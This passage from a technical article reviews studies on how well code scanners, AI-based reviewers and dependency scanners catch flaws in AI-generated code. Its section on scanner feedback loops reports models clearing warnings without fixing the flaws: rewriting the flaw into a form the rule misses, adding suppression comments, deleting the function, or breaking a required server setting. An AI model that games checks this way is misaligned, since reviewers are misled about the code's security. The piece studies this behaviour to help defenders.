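| Uncontrolled use of memory or computing time (CWE-400) | 27 | Yes |
| Random number generator unsuitable for security (CWE-338) | 15 | No |
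| Values that are not random enough (CWE-330) | 14 | Yes |
| Password hashing with too little effort (CWE-916) | 9 | No |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 7 | Yes |
| File name under outside control (CWE-73) | 6 | No |
| Resource use without a limit (CWE-770) | 6 | No |
| Missing authorization (CWE-862) | 6 | No |

A "no" in the last column suggests that the scanners had no rule for the weakness. For CWE-338, the "no" may partly reflect how the weaknesses are labeled, since Bandit warned about the closely related CWE-330. A "yes" means that a rule existed but did not catch these cases.

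The 14.53% figure is a poor guide to everyday generated code because most of the samples came from collections of risky or deliberately vulnerable programs. RedCode accounts for 106 of the 120 confirmed cases, and CyberNative, the collection of model-written code, accounts for 12. In SecurityEval, whose tasks are closest to ordinary programming, only 2 of 37 suspicions were confirmed.

One small model both proposed the flaws and tested them, so it may have confirmed its own mistakes, and no person checked the results. Pourleyli and colleagues note that it confirmed every suspicion about weak randomness. Often it only had to show that the program used an ordinary random number generator, which was probably why it suspected a flaw. The first three rows of the table, which cover resource use and weak randomness, make up 56 of the 120 confirmed cases. These flaws are among the easiest to demonstrate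 and often do less damage than the others.

The true share could also be higher than 14.53%. The researchers did not attack the 419 clean files in which the model flagged nothing suspicious, and some attacks may have failed only because the container had no network access.

### Running several tools

Running more than one scanner might cover the gaps in each. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, 2022) tested this with six analyzers on 27 real programs with 192 known vulnerabilities. Earlier tests on artificial bugs had often reported detection rates of around 80%.

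The best single tool missed 47% of real vulnerabilities under the most lenient scoring, which counted any warning in an affected function as a detection. It missed 80% under the strictest scoring, which required the tool to flag every affected function and identify the right class of flaw. The best combinations of tools missed between 30% and 69%.

Under the lenient scoring, the best combination of tools found 34 more vulnerabilities than the best single tool, but it also flagged another 15% of the 55,203 functions. Reviewers would have about 8,300 more functions to read, or more than 240 for each extra vulnerability, although some of those functions may have contained undiscovered flaws. The tools in the study date from around 2020 or earlier, so the exact rates are out of date.

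A second scanner helps only if it catches vulnerabilities the first one misses. CodeQL added little to Semgrep on the GPT-4o programs, and neither tool found any of the 30 access-control vulnerabilities.

### Writing rules for the project

A team can turn its own knowledge into rules. For the invoice application, a Semgrep rule could look like this:

```yaml
patterns:
  - pattern: Invoice.query.filter(...)
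  - pattern-not: Invoice.query.filter(..., Invoice.account_id == current_user.id, ...)
```

The rule matches invoice queries that lack the ownership condition, so it flags the flawed endpoint but not the repaired one. It also wrongly flags a page where the company's accountants are allowed to see all invoices, and it misses `Invoice.query.get(invoice_id)`, which fetches the same record by another method. A team can avoid many of these errors by putting the ownership condition in one shared function and writing a rule that flags direct invoice queries anywhere else, which is an easy pattern to match.

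Someone still has to think of a scanner's rule before the flaw appears. FLINT is designed to infer such rules automatically. If at least two functions that handle the same kind of record have a stricter check than a third, it reports the third. It found the Mattermost flaw this way, but the comparison added only one detection on a test set of 41 known vulnerable endpoints. It also misses the flaw when all the functions lack the check.

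Rules can also come from past vulnerabilities. In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM (2026) derived 1,033 rules from the fixes for known flaws in many open-source projects. A language model then examines each place in the code that matches a rule. The researchers tested this on an old version of Pillow, a Python image library, with 21 vulnerabilities that developers later found and fixed. Only five of these reached the model. Fourteen matched no rule's search pattern, eight of them because no rule covered that kind of weakness, and an automatic filter discarded the other two. Even a very large set of rules can therefore miss most of a project's flaws.

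### AI-based scanners

Vendors now sell scanners that use a language model to reason about code instead of matching it against rules. Anthropic released one, Claude Code Security, as a research preview in February 2026. According to *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the tool traces data and the interactions between components, checks its own findings in several stages, and proposes fixes for a person to approve. CSIS adds that the tool cannot see a live system's settings and infrastructure, and that it lacks the context to fully understand what a complex application should do. CSIS relies on Anthropic's description and reports no tests of its own.

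An earlier comparison, Gnieciak and Szandala's *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025), found that language models caught more flaws than conventional scanners in ten small C# projects with 63 known flaws. Three models had F1 scores of 0.75 to 0.80, against 0.26 to 0.55 for SonarQube, CodeQL and Snyk Code, but the models' output was noisier and often pointed to the wrong line. Most of the flaws were kinds that rules can describe, such as SQL injection and hard-coded passwords, so the comparison does not show whether a model can work out access rules such as who may read an invoice.

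Duarte and colleagues' study does. They gave an agent running on the open model MiniMax-2.5 up to 200 steps to look for access-control flaws in each application. It found 3 of the 30, and in most cases it declared itself finished long before the limit. Their own system, ABSENTIA, gives the same model a procedure:

1. It makes a list of every web address the application answers, with the code behind each.
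2. For each address, the model writes down what the code should guarantee, for instance that an invoice goes only to the account that owns it.
3. The model looks for the code that enforces the guarantee.
4. It tries to describe a request that the program would accept and the guarantee forbids. If it succeeds, it reports a flaw.

With this procedure, the model found 19 of the 30. So a model can often infer from the code what CSIS considers out of reach, at least when the data model or neighbouring code reveals it. But this leaves a lot to read, because ABSENTIA produced an average of 77 reports per application. A second model confirmed about half of the reports it sampled, and a security researcher who checked a smaller sample confirmed 42%. The median cost of a scan was $44.

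A reviewer usually has a smaller task, because the pull request already shows which endpoint has changed. In the FLINT study, Yang and colleagues named the endpoint and asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, to find its access-control flaws. Both ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and could read the whole project. Claude Code flagged 92% of the vulnerable versions and 12% of the repaired ones, while Codex CLI flagged 97% and 23%. The models and test cases differ from those of Duarte and colleagues, but both results suggest that an agent does much better when asked a specific question than when asked to find whatever is wrong.

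The agents were worse at locating the fault than at flagging the endpoint. On 41 of the newly discovered flaws, Claude Code flagged 34 endpoints but pointed to within five lines of the vulnerable operation in only 21 cases. Codex CLI flagged 40 endpoints and came that close in only 23 cases.

### Codex Security and Anthropic's harness in code review

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SecPRBench, the closest test to a reviewer's situation. It uses 265 real changes that introduced a vulnerability into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. An agent receives the change, its description and the rest of the code, and gets credit only if it explains the actual cause of the flaw.

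The researchers tested two models with and without a security harness, a program that gives the model instructions and tools for the job. The harnesses were OpenAI's Codex Security and Anthropic's Defending Code, which is openly available and is a separate product from Claude Code Security.

| | Vulnerabilities explained | Findings per change | Cost per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 sol | 55.8% | 1.7 | $0.74 (mean) |
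| GPT-5.6 sol with Codex Security | 47.5% | 1.2 | $3.74 (mean) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.8% | 2.5 | $0.35 (median) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with Defending Code | 81.5% | 8.4 | $3.65 (median) |

With Codex Security, the model reported no problems for 72 of the 265 changes, compared with 41 without it. That may suit a team that wants few false alarms, but the benchmark did not measure how many findings were wrong. Defending Code found more flaws, partly by reporting more than three times as many problems. Switching to the newer GPT-6 sol made a bigger difference than adding either harness, and it explained 76.2% of the vulnerabilities without one.

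On average, eight models detected 51.5% of flaws in a program's logic and 73.1% of memory errors. In 68% of the misses, the models reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. For example, one change to curl left a pointer to memory that the program later released. All eight models reported something in that file, but four described it as memory the program never released and others as a logic error. A reviewer who finds that the explanation is wrong may dismiss the comment and approve the flawed code.

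These changes were in C, C++ and Rust, and the projects are all public. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) also tests private code, and covers ordinary bugs as well as security flaws. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of known bugs in public projects within its first five comments. On private projects at one large company, performance dropped by up to 25.5%. The researchers attribute part of the drop to bugs that nobody can confirm from the changed lines without knowing the project. Some agents also relied on misleading descriptions and comments in the code, which is a particular risk if the model that made the mistake also wrote the description.

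### Ten scans of the same code

A conventional scanner gives the same warnings every time it runs on the same code, but an AI-based one does not, so a single clean result from an AI-based scanner is weaker evidence than it seems. Wu and colleagues at IBM scanned the same version of Pillow ten times with their rules and the small model gpt-5-mini. Each scan produced a similar number of findings, between 125 and 147, but the findings themselves varied. Together the scans reported 243 different places in the code, of which only 56 appeared in all ten scans and 55 appeared in just one. Ten scans with Codex Security overlapped even less.

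Results can vary less between runs when the unit of analysis is larger. Duarte and colleagues ran ABSENTIA five times on eight of the smaller applications, each with one known flaw. It found four of the flaws in every run, two in only some runs, and two in none. On average, a run found 68% of the eight flaws.

No single AI-based scanner finds everything the others find, either. On an old version of the encryption library wolfSSL, with 64 flaws that the developers later disclosed, Codex Security running GPT-5.5 found 22 and Anthropic's harness running Claude Opus 4.8 found 15. IBM's system found the most, 33, but its makers ran the comparison and tested only one program. All the systems together found 43. One flaw that they all missed could make the library reuse a number that must be different for every encrypted message. No single call in such code is wrong by itself, so a reviewer has to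 know the requirement and follow the number from one message to the next.

Repeated scans can find some of what one scan misses. Of the five Pillow vulnerabilities that reached IBM's model, a typical scan reported one, and the ten scans together reported four. Repeated scans could not find the other 16 Pillow vulnerabilities, because the model never received the code that contained them.

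## Dependency scanners and the packages that models choose

Most programs also rely on code from outside packages, which the reviewer of a change rarely reads. When an author or a coding agent adds a package, the pull request may show only one new line with a name and a version. That line doesn't show whether the package has a known vulnerability, and few reviewers remember which versions of which packages do. So when a dependency scanner's warning is correct, the reviewer would usually have missed the problem without it. This is less often true of correct warnings from a code scanner.

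### How a dependency scanner works

Suppose a change adds `requests==2.31.0` to a project's list of packages, along with this code:

```python
import requests
prices = requests.get("https://api.example.com/prices").json()
```

`requests` is a popular Python package for fetching data from the web. A dependency scanner handles the new line in four steps:

1. It reads the project's manifest, the file that lists the packages the project uses directly.
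2. It works out the indirect dependencies, which are the packages that those packages need in turn. `requests` needs four, including `urllib3`.
3. It looks up each name and version in a database of known vulnerabilities. One record, CVE-2024-35195, covers every version of `requests` before 2.32.0.
4. It reports the match, usually with a severity rating and the first repaired version.

The record describes a bug in how the package handles a session, which is a series of requests. If the first request to a website turns off the check of the site's certificate, later requests to that site in the same session skip the check too, even if the program turns it back on. The program above is not at risk because it makes only one request and never turns off the check, although the warning is correct about the package.

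A dependency scanner looks for flaws that have already been reported, so it makes different mistakes from a code scanner. It may have the wrong list of packages or a faulty record of a flaw, or it may report a real flaw that cannot affect the program.

The list of packages is the easiest of these to get right. A manifest often allows a range of versions and leaves out indirect dependencies, but many package managers also produce a lock file, which records the exact version of everything installed. Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, gave two tools the lock files of more than 1,900 open-source projects, and both tools listed every package correctly. Only 741 of the 2,414 projects they collected came with a lock file in the main folder. The researchers tried to generate the missing ones automatically and succeeded for 96% of the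 Rust projects but only 19% of the Python ones.

### Different scanners on the same project

The databases cause more disagreement. In *A comparative study of vulnerability reporting by software composition analysis tools*, Imtiaz, Thorn and Williams (2021) ran nine scanners on OpenMRS, a web application for medical records, in 2020. The scanners' counts ranged from 17 to 332 vulnerable Java dependencies and from 32 to 239 vulnerable JavaScript dependencies.

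OWASP Dependency-Check's list of 332 was the longest but not the best. It included parts of OpenMRS itself and listed the same vulnerabilities again for each of their modules. It also reported one flaw in the Spring framework under five package names, while four other tools reported it under one.

The tools also differed on which versions a vulnerability affects. For version 1.7.0 of the Java package `commons-beanutils`, three tools reported the same two vulnerabilities. Two others each reported a different one of the two, and Snyk reported neither because its database listed 1.8.0 as the first affected version.

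Newer scanners can agree much more closely. When Zhou and colleagues ran Grype and Trivy on lists made from lock files, Grype reported 5,615 vulnerabilities and Trivy 5,555. But most of these warnings may not matter to the projects. The researchers checked 113 of them by hand, from 16 projects, and confirmed only nine, in four of the projects. They call the other 92% false positives, mainly because the program never uses the vulnerable code, though many are not strictly false, since the package does have the flaw. Sixteen projects are too few to treat 92% as a general rate.

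### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis is meant to filter out irrelevant warnings. The tool needs data on which function in the package contains the flaw. It then builds a call graph, a map of which functions can call which others in the program and its packages. If no path leads from the program's own code to the vulnerable function, the tool drops the warning or lowers its priority.

Published measurements suggest that this removes a large share of irrelevant warnings. *SCARVA* (2026) reports that a tool called VulTracer eliminated 94% of the false positives from npm audit, the scanner built into JavaScript's main package manager. Zhou and colleagues report that analysing function calls reduced false positives by 61.9%. On their sample, that would still leave roughly four irrelevant warnings for each relevant one.

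Reachability analysis would probably not remove the warning about `requests`, because `requests.get` opens a session internally and so the program does reach the faulty code. The program is safe only because it never turns off the certificate check. *VEX-Bench* (2026) notes more generally that whether an attacker can exploit reachable code may also depend on the program's configuration and environment. It adds that even identifying the vulnerable function can be difficult. Zhou and colleagues found that the main public databases often don't name the function in a form that tools can use.

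Missed paths are more serious for a reviewer, because they make a real danger look irrelevant. A program may choose which function to call while it is running, for instance by reading its name from a settings file, and the call graph may then omit that call. By Rice's theorem, no tool can be right about reachability in every program. Foo, Yeo and colleagues (2019) found in *The Dynamics of Software Composition Analysis* that call graphs built without running the program caused both kinds of error on real projects, and that adding calls observed while the program ran improved the results.

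Eclipse Steady, one of the tools in the OpenMRS study, gave 2,489 warnings about Java packages and analysed each in two ways. Its call graph found a path to the vulnerable code for 54 warnings, and running the project's tests executed the vulnerable code for 41. Only 13 warnings were in both groups. A team that kept only the warnings with a path in the call graph would have dropped 28 whose vulnerable code had run. For 11 of those 28, the call graph showed no use of the affected package at all.

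Running the tests cannot replace the call graph, because the tests covered only about 20% of the OpenMRS code. Even when vulnerable code runs, an attacker may not be able to exploit it. But the figures are a good reason to read warnings marked "not reachable" later rather than delete them.

### A match says little about urgency

By mid-November 2026, VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities recorded that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, or about 1,400 of the 100,000.

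If a scanner matches 50 vulnerabilities in a project, and each has a 1.4% chance of being one that attackers use, there is about an even chance that attackers use none of them. Real matches are not a random draw, because attackers may prefer widely used packages. Still, a match alone gives a reviewer little reason to drop other work. The reviewer also needs to know whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether the program uses the affected code in a dangerous way, and whether a fixed version exists.

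Some tools show whether code to exploit a vulnerability is public. In the OpenMRS study, Snyk listed a working exploit for 10 of the 310 vulnerabilities it found and no public exploit for 218. This information can go out of date, since someone may publish an exploit after the scan.

Many teams use update bots such as Dependabot, which open a pull request when a newer version of a package is available. A 2017 study by Mirhosseini and Parnin, cited in *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026), found that projects with such bots upgrade 1.6 times as often as projects without them. Maintainers who adopt a bot may already care more about updates, so the bot may not account for the whole difference. *YUL* also cites a 2018 study by Kula and others, in which 81.5% of the systems kept outdated dependencies.

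These figures are only indirect evidence of how developers treat security alerts. The upgrade counts don't distinguish a developer who checked an alert and correctly decided that the old version was safe from one who never read it. Without knowing which alerts mattered, we can't tell from upgrade rates how many real dangers developers overlooked.

### Old versions from memory

Dependency scanners have more to check in generated code because models often write version numbers from memory. Sharma and colleagues gave two coding agents 60 tasks that invited using a package without naming one, and ran each task three times. When the agents used the expected package, Claude Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in 29% of runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%.

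Most of the outdated versions were in scripts for GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs such as tests. Both agents chose an outdated version in all 30 of those runs. Excluding those runs, the rates fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. Neither agent chose an outdated version in the Python or JavaScript tasks, mainly because they used installation commands that fetch the newest release. However, the researchers counted any version as outdated if a newer one existed, so these are not rates of vulnerable code.

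In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 Python questions from Stack Overflow and asked them to write a version number beside each imported package. Depending on the model, 36.7% to 55.7% of the answers involved at least one version with a known vulnerability. The models often chose the same release. For `requests`, 75% of the version numbers they gave were 2.31.0, the version in the example above.

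Those percentages overstate the effect of the models' choices. The researchers included only packages with at least one recorded vulnerability. When a model gave no version, they substituted the newest release as of February 2026, which could also be vulnerable. Django 6.0.1 was the vulnerable version they counted most often, 400 times across all ten models. It is newer than the training data of almost all the models, so the substitution must explain most of those cases.

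Results for GPT-5.4 give a rough idea of how much old versions add to the risk. When it wrote versions beside the imports, it specified a version for 95% of them, and 46.2% of its answers were exposed to a known vulnerability. When it wrote a separate list of packages, it specified versions for only 6%, so the researchers used the newest release for nearly all the others, and 28.1% of answers were exposed. The 18-percentage-point difference is a better estimate of the harm from remembered versions than the full 46.2%, although the packages also varied somewhat between the two sets of answers.

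Known vulnerabilities are much rarer in the changes that agents submit to real projects. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, examined 117,062 dependency changes in popular GitHub projects. Of the versions that agents added or updated to, 2.46% had a vulnerability that was already public when the pull request was opened, compared with 1.64% of those that people chose. A fixed version was available for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices, but moving to it required a major upgrade in 37% of cases, compared with 13% for people. Major upgrades are more likely to break existing code, so a reviewer who asks for one may be asking for much more work than changing a version number.

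Agents' changes also introduced 98 more vulnerabilities than they fixed, while people's changes fixed 1,316 more than they introduced. This comparison is less fair than the one between 2.46% and 1.64%, because people may have opened many of their pull requests to fix vulnerable packages. Singla and colleagues say they do not know whether agents and people had similar tasks.

It is unclear how often a reviewer will see a new package in an agent's pull request. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found new packages in only 1.3% of 26,760 requests. Singla and colleagues, who drew on the same larger collection, counted about 24,000 added dependencies in 33,596 agent requests. Either a few requests added many packages, or the two studies counted additions differently.

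### Packages that do not exist

Models also name packages that nobody has ever published. Installing one usually fails, but anyone can register an unclaimed name on PyPI or npm, the main public registries for Python and JavaScript. In an attack called slopsquatting, an attacker who knows which names models tend to invent publishes malware under one of them. *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) traces the word to a conversation in April 2025 about how someone could use registries' logs of failed requests to find the most valuable names to register.

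In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues made the first large measurement of how often models name packages that do not exist. They had 16 models write 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples and collected 2.23 million package names. Of these, 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist, and 205,474 of the nonexistent names were distinct. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

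Not all of these names appeared in the generated code. Only about 7% of the outputs contained an installation command, so the researchers also asked each model twice which packages the task or the code required. The 19.7% figure therefore covers packages named in the models' answers, including many that a reviewer would never see in a pull request.

The attack depends on a model repeating its mistakes. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package name and ran each one ten more times. The same name appeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. An attacker can find the names that recur by running the same prompt repeatedly.

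Newer models invent package names less often than the 2024 average, but no less often than the best models of that year. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the earlier study's prompts on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of their package mentions were invented, and 2.2% to 3.4% of all responses contained at least one invented name. All five models invented 104 of the same names, so a malicious package registered under one of them could reach users of several companies' models.

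These models answered without tools. A coding agent that tries to install a missing package gets an error and can correct itself, so the rate in finished pull requests may be lower. The rate may be higher for other languages and smaller models. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), an older DeepSeek model with 6.7 billion parameters invented 10% of its JavaScript packages and 45% of its Rust packages.

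Few people seem to have registered the invented names so far. Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 names, about 1%, had been registered after roughly six months. At least one of the 25 had contained malware, but Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or defenders. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

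### Which check catches which package

A tool that matches known vulnerabilities finds no record for an invented name, and therefore gives no warning. It is equally silent about a malicious package published this morning, because nobody has reported it yet. To the reviewer, either result can look the same as a clean result for a well-maintained package. Other checks can fill some of these gaps:

| Package in the change | Known-vulnerability match | Does it exist? | How old is it? | Who publishes it? |
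|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real package, version with a known flaw | Warns | Passes | Usually passes | Passes |
| Invented name, not registered | Silent | Fails | No data | No data |
| Invented name, registered by an attacker last week | Silent until someone reports it | Passes | Looks suspicious | May look suspicious |
| Old, poor-quality package with a familiar name | Usually silent | Passes | Passes | May look suspicious |
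| New malicious release from a stolen publisher account | Silent until someone reports it | Passes | Suspicious only if the tool checks the release date | Passes |

Checking whether a package exists is easy, but Spracklen and colleagues point out that an attacker can defeat the check by registering the name. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) therefore combines the check with a classifier that uses ten features of a package's name and its PyPI record. Half of the names the system flagged were already registered as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, so the existence check alone would have passed them.

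One of their examples is `pil`. Python programs load the image library Pillow with `import PIL`, so a model may assume that the package is also called `pil` and wrongly give an instruction to install it under that name. A tool that treats every import as a package name also raises false alarms on correct imports like this one. Churilov made that mistake in earlier versions of the study, and correcting it was the largest of several changes that together lowered the models' rates by about a fifth.

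A check during code review may also come too late to protect the author. Some malicious packages run their code during installation, so an agent that has installed one to test its work may already have infected the author's computer. Rejecting the pull request still protects everyone else who would have installed the package.

Sharma and colleagues built YUL to act earlier, checking each package against its registry before the agent can write it into the manifest. It rejects nonexistent names and outdated versions. When the agents first chose an outdated version, they ended up with the newest one in 39 of 42 cases for Opus and 52 of 54 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek sometimes treated YUL's corrections as a possible attack because the suggested releases were newer than its training data. In one run, it repeatedly described a real version as nonexistent.

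Insisting on the newest version conflicts with checking a package's age. Some teams wait several days before they accept a release, which gives others time to discover malware in it. YUL would push an agent towards the newest release, even one published minutes earlier. But waiting is risky when the new release fixes a flaw that attackers already use, so a reviewer needs to know why a version was released as well as when.

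## What a clean scan means when the model has seen the scanner

YUL checks an agent's packages before a reviewer sees the change, and developers can use code scanners in the same way. A program runs the scanner on the generated code, sends any warnings back to the model and asks for a new version. It repeats this until no warnings remain or the model reaches a fixed limit on attempts. The reviewer receives only the last version, usually with a clean scan.

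*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies on improving generated code, 124 of which fed the output of a scanner, compiler or similar tool back to the model. These feedback loops reliably reduced the number of problems that the same tool reported, often by a large amount.

There is an argument that the resulting clean scan is weaker evidence for the reviewer:

1. The model only hears about flaws that the scanner can detect, so all the others stay in the code.
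2. A warning can disappear while the flaw remains.
3. Nearly every change now arrives with a clean scan, so the result no longer helps a reviewer decide where to look.

Whether a clean scan really means less after feedback depends on how often the model fixes the flaw behind a warning. On the 1,080 GPT-4o programs, CodeQL flagged 143 of the 421 flawed ones and missed 278, and a clean result lowered the chance of a flaw from 39% to 32%. Suppose that the model had revised every flagged program until CodeQL gave no warning, without breaking anything or adding new flaws:

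| Share of flagged flaws that the model really fixes | Flawed programs left | Chance of a flaw after a clean scan |
|---|---|---|
| All | 278 | 26% |
| Half | About 350 | 32% |
| None | 421 | 39% |

A clean scan after feedback is stronger evidence of secure code than a clean scan without feedback if the model fixes more than about half of the flagged flaws, and weaker evidence if it fixes fewer. Either way, the reviewer no longer has the warnings to help find the flaws that remain. If the model fixes half, about 70 flaws that CodeQL had flagged are still in the code without a warning.

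### Four ways to clear a warning

The earlier SQL injection example shows how a warning can go away. A Semgrep rule flagged the original line because it joined text with a plus sign inside `execute`. Each of these versions stops the warning:

```python
# The value goes to the database separately
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = %s", (user_id,))

# The same flaw in a form that the rule does not match
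cursor.execute(f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = {user_id}")

# The same flaw with a suppression comment
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = " + user_id)  # nosemgrep
```

The model can also delete the whole function, which removes both the flaw and the requested page. Either a rule with more patterns or data-flow analysis would catch the second version.

### Twelve cleaner scans, two security gains

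To find out how often fewer warnings mean safer code, researchers need a measure of security that does not come from the scanner. Lunghi and colleagues used three sets of Python tasks that provide one:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Measure of security | Working but insecure DeepSeek programs that the scanners flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 140 tasks built around dangerous weaknesses | Security tests | 4% |
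| BaxBench | 84 web applications | Attacks on the running program | 32% |
| RiskyPy | 73 tasks whose solutions tend to trigger scanners | A language model acting as judge | 94% |

They compared five strategies, each limited to five rounds:

- **Steering** runs Semgrep after every line. When Semgrep gives a warning, Steering deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the warning and a recommended fix to the prompt, and lets the model continue.
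- **Comment** also runs Semgrep after every line, but puts the warning into the code as a comment in which the model promises to avoid the problem.
- **FDSP** waits for the finished program. The model turns Bandit's report into several possible fixes and tries each until Bandit gives no warning. Lunghi and colleagues also ran a version with Semgrep.
- **PromSec** never shows the model the warnings. A neural network alters a map of the program's structure, a language model rewrites the code to match, and Bandit decides when to stop.
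- **Self-Refine** uses no scanner. The model criticizes and revises its own code, which shows how much revision achieves by itself.

The models were DeepSeek-V4.1-flash and two older ones, Qwen2.5-72B and the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-14B.

On SecEvalPlus, between 62% and 87% of the working programs failed a security test, depending on the model, and the scanners flagged at most 5.6% of the insecure ones. Even a model that fixed every flagged flaw would have left more than 94% of the insecure programs unchanged. No strategy significantly improved security on this benchmark.

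RiskyPy is the most favourable case for scanner feedback. These are the results for DeepSeek:

| Strategy | Works, no warnings | Works and is secure | Works | Output tokens (no feedback = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 10.0% | 52.5% | 96.3% | 1 |
| Steering | 57.1% | 64.4% | 82.2% | 1.7 |
| Comment | 22.4% | 45.7% | 81.3% | 1.9 |
| FDSP with Bandit | 53.9% | 66.2% | 77.6% | 9.8 |
| FDSP with Semgrep | 58.4% | 61.6% | 71.7% | 8.5 |
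| PromSec | 8.2% | 44.7% | 77.6% | 24.1 |
| Self-Refine | 26.5% | 63.5% | 89.5% | 18.3 |

Steering, Comment and the two versions of FDSP all pass warnings to the model. Testing each on three models gives 12 comparisons with code written without feedback. The share of programs that worked and drew no warnings rose significantly in all 12, by 12 to 48 percentage points. The share that worked and were secure rose significantly in only two, Steering and FDSP with Bandit, both on DeepSeek.

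The gap was especially wide for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and FDSP with Semgrep. Feedback raised the number of programs without a Semgrep warning from 19 to 72 of 73, but only 34 of the 73 still worked. All 34 had clean scans, and the judge considered 20 of them secure. Without feedback, the model had produced 23 working and secure programs.

Broken code is a common reason for clean scans. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) tested three older methods for making models write secure code, including PromSec. Between 37% and 60% of the outputs that passed as secure did not work. Static analyzers overstated security by a factor of 7 to 21 compared with a strict standard that required each program to pass two scanners, a language model's review and the tests. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) likewise found that such methods often make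 code more secure but less functional.

Many published gains were measured with the same scanner that guided the model, which makes them hard to interpret. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, for example, Surikov sent CodeQL and Bandit warnings to four Claude models and scored the revised programs with the same two scanners. Warnings fell by 29% to 69%, although 15% to 22% of the revisions introduced a new kind of warning. Surikov ran no functional tests, so some of the improvement could come from revisions that broke the programs.

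### A server that nobody can reach

People often ignore false positives, which leaves the code as it was. Models tend to act on them, and can break a working program in the process. BaxBench requires each web application to accept connections from outside its container, the closed environment in which it runs. Semgrep has a rule against this setting because it can expose a server to the public:

```python
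app.run(host="0.0.0.0", port=5000)    # what the task requires
app.run(host="127.0.0.1", port=5000)  # what satisfies the rule
```

With the second line, only programs inside the container can connect. Steering's prompt told the models to follow a recommendation only if it did not conflict with the task. The models still removed the required setting in 79 of the 83 cases where the rule had flagged a working program.

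An application that nobody can reach is also hard to attack. With Steering, the rate of successful attacks on DeepSeek's applications fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the share of applications that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%. The share that both worked and withstood the attacks fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. A functional test in a realistic environment would show at once that an application was unreachable, while a reviewer reading the changed line might well mistake it for a sensible precaution.

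### How many warnings ended in a repair

Lunghi and colleagues also traced what happened each time a Semgrep rule interrupted Steering, by comparing the final program with the one the same model had written without feedback:

| Outcome | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning gone, program works and is secure | 64 | 15 | 1 |
| Warning gone, program works but is still insecure | 28 | 20 | 9 |
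| Feedback broke the program | 32 | 51 | 24 |
| Warning remained, or the program was already secure | 220 | 204 | 60 |
| Program was already broken | 10 | 30 | 12 |

Among initially insecure programs that still worked after the warning disappeared, DeepSeek had made 64 of 92 secure, or 70%. The two Qwen models had done so for 15 of 35 and 1 of 10. For the GPT-4o programs, the model had to fix about half of the flagged flaws for a clean scan to be as good evidence of security as it was without feedback. If these rates carried over to those programs, feedback would make a clean scan better evidence with DeepSeek and worse evidence with either Qwen model. The true repair rates are probably somewhat higher, because a program with any other flaw counted as insecure even if the model had fixed the flagged one.

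The size of the necessary fix also matters. Replacing Python's standard XML parser with a safer one takes little more than a different import, and the warning about that parser did more good than harm with two of the three models. Removing `eval`, a function that runs text as code, usually means rewriting the code around it. DeepSeek removed it successfully in 21 of 33 cases and broke no programs, while Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 2 of 63 and broke 23.

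Feedback improves the code when the model is capable and the warnings are suitable. Steering raised DeepSeek's share of working and secure programs on RiskyPy from 52.5% to 64.4%. If tests had removed the broken programs, 78% of the programs reaching the reviewer would have been secure, up from 55%, though part of this rise may come from insecure programs that stopped working. Reviewers also don't have to find, explain and recheck the simple faults that the loop removes. Self-Refine did almost as well without a scanner but used more than ten times as many tokens, so the warnings mostly reduced the number of tokens needed for the improvement.

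The pattern is similar for newer models. Kadam ran a loop with Bandit and two other tools on Claude Opus 5.5 and three open models. With Opus, the share of programs with a reported security issue fell from 42.7% to 13.8%. The share that both worked and were secure rose only from 58.5% to 61.5% on BaxBench and from 74.9% to 79.9% on CWEval, a benchmark that tests both function and security. Neither rise exceeded the margin of error. Across all four models and both benchmarks, this share rose by 3 to 8 points, but only two of the eight rises were clearly more than chance.

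The loop also called the model up to four times per program, compared with once without the loop. As an alternative, Kadam had each model write four programs and kept the one with the fewest weighted warnings among those that passed the example tests. This did about as well as the loop on BaxBench and CWEval.

### Suppression comments

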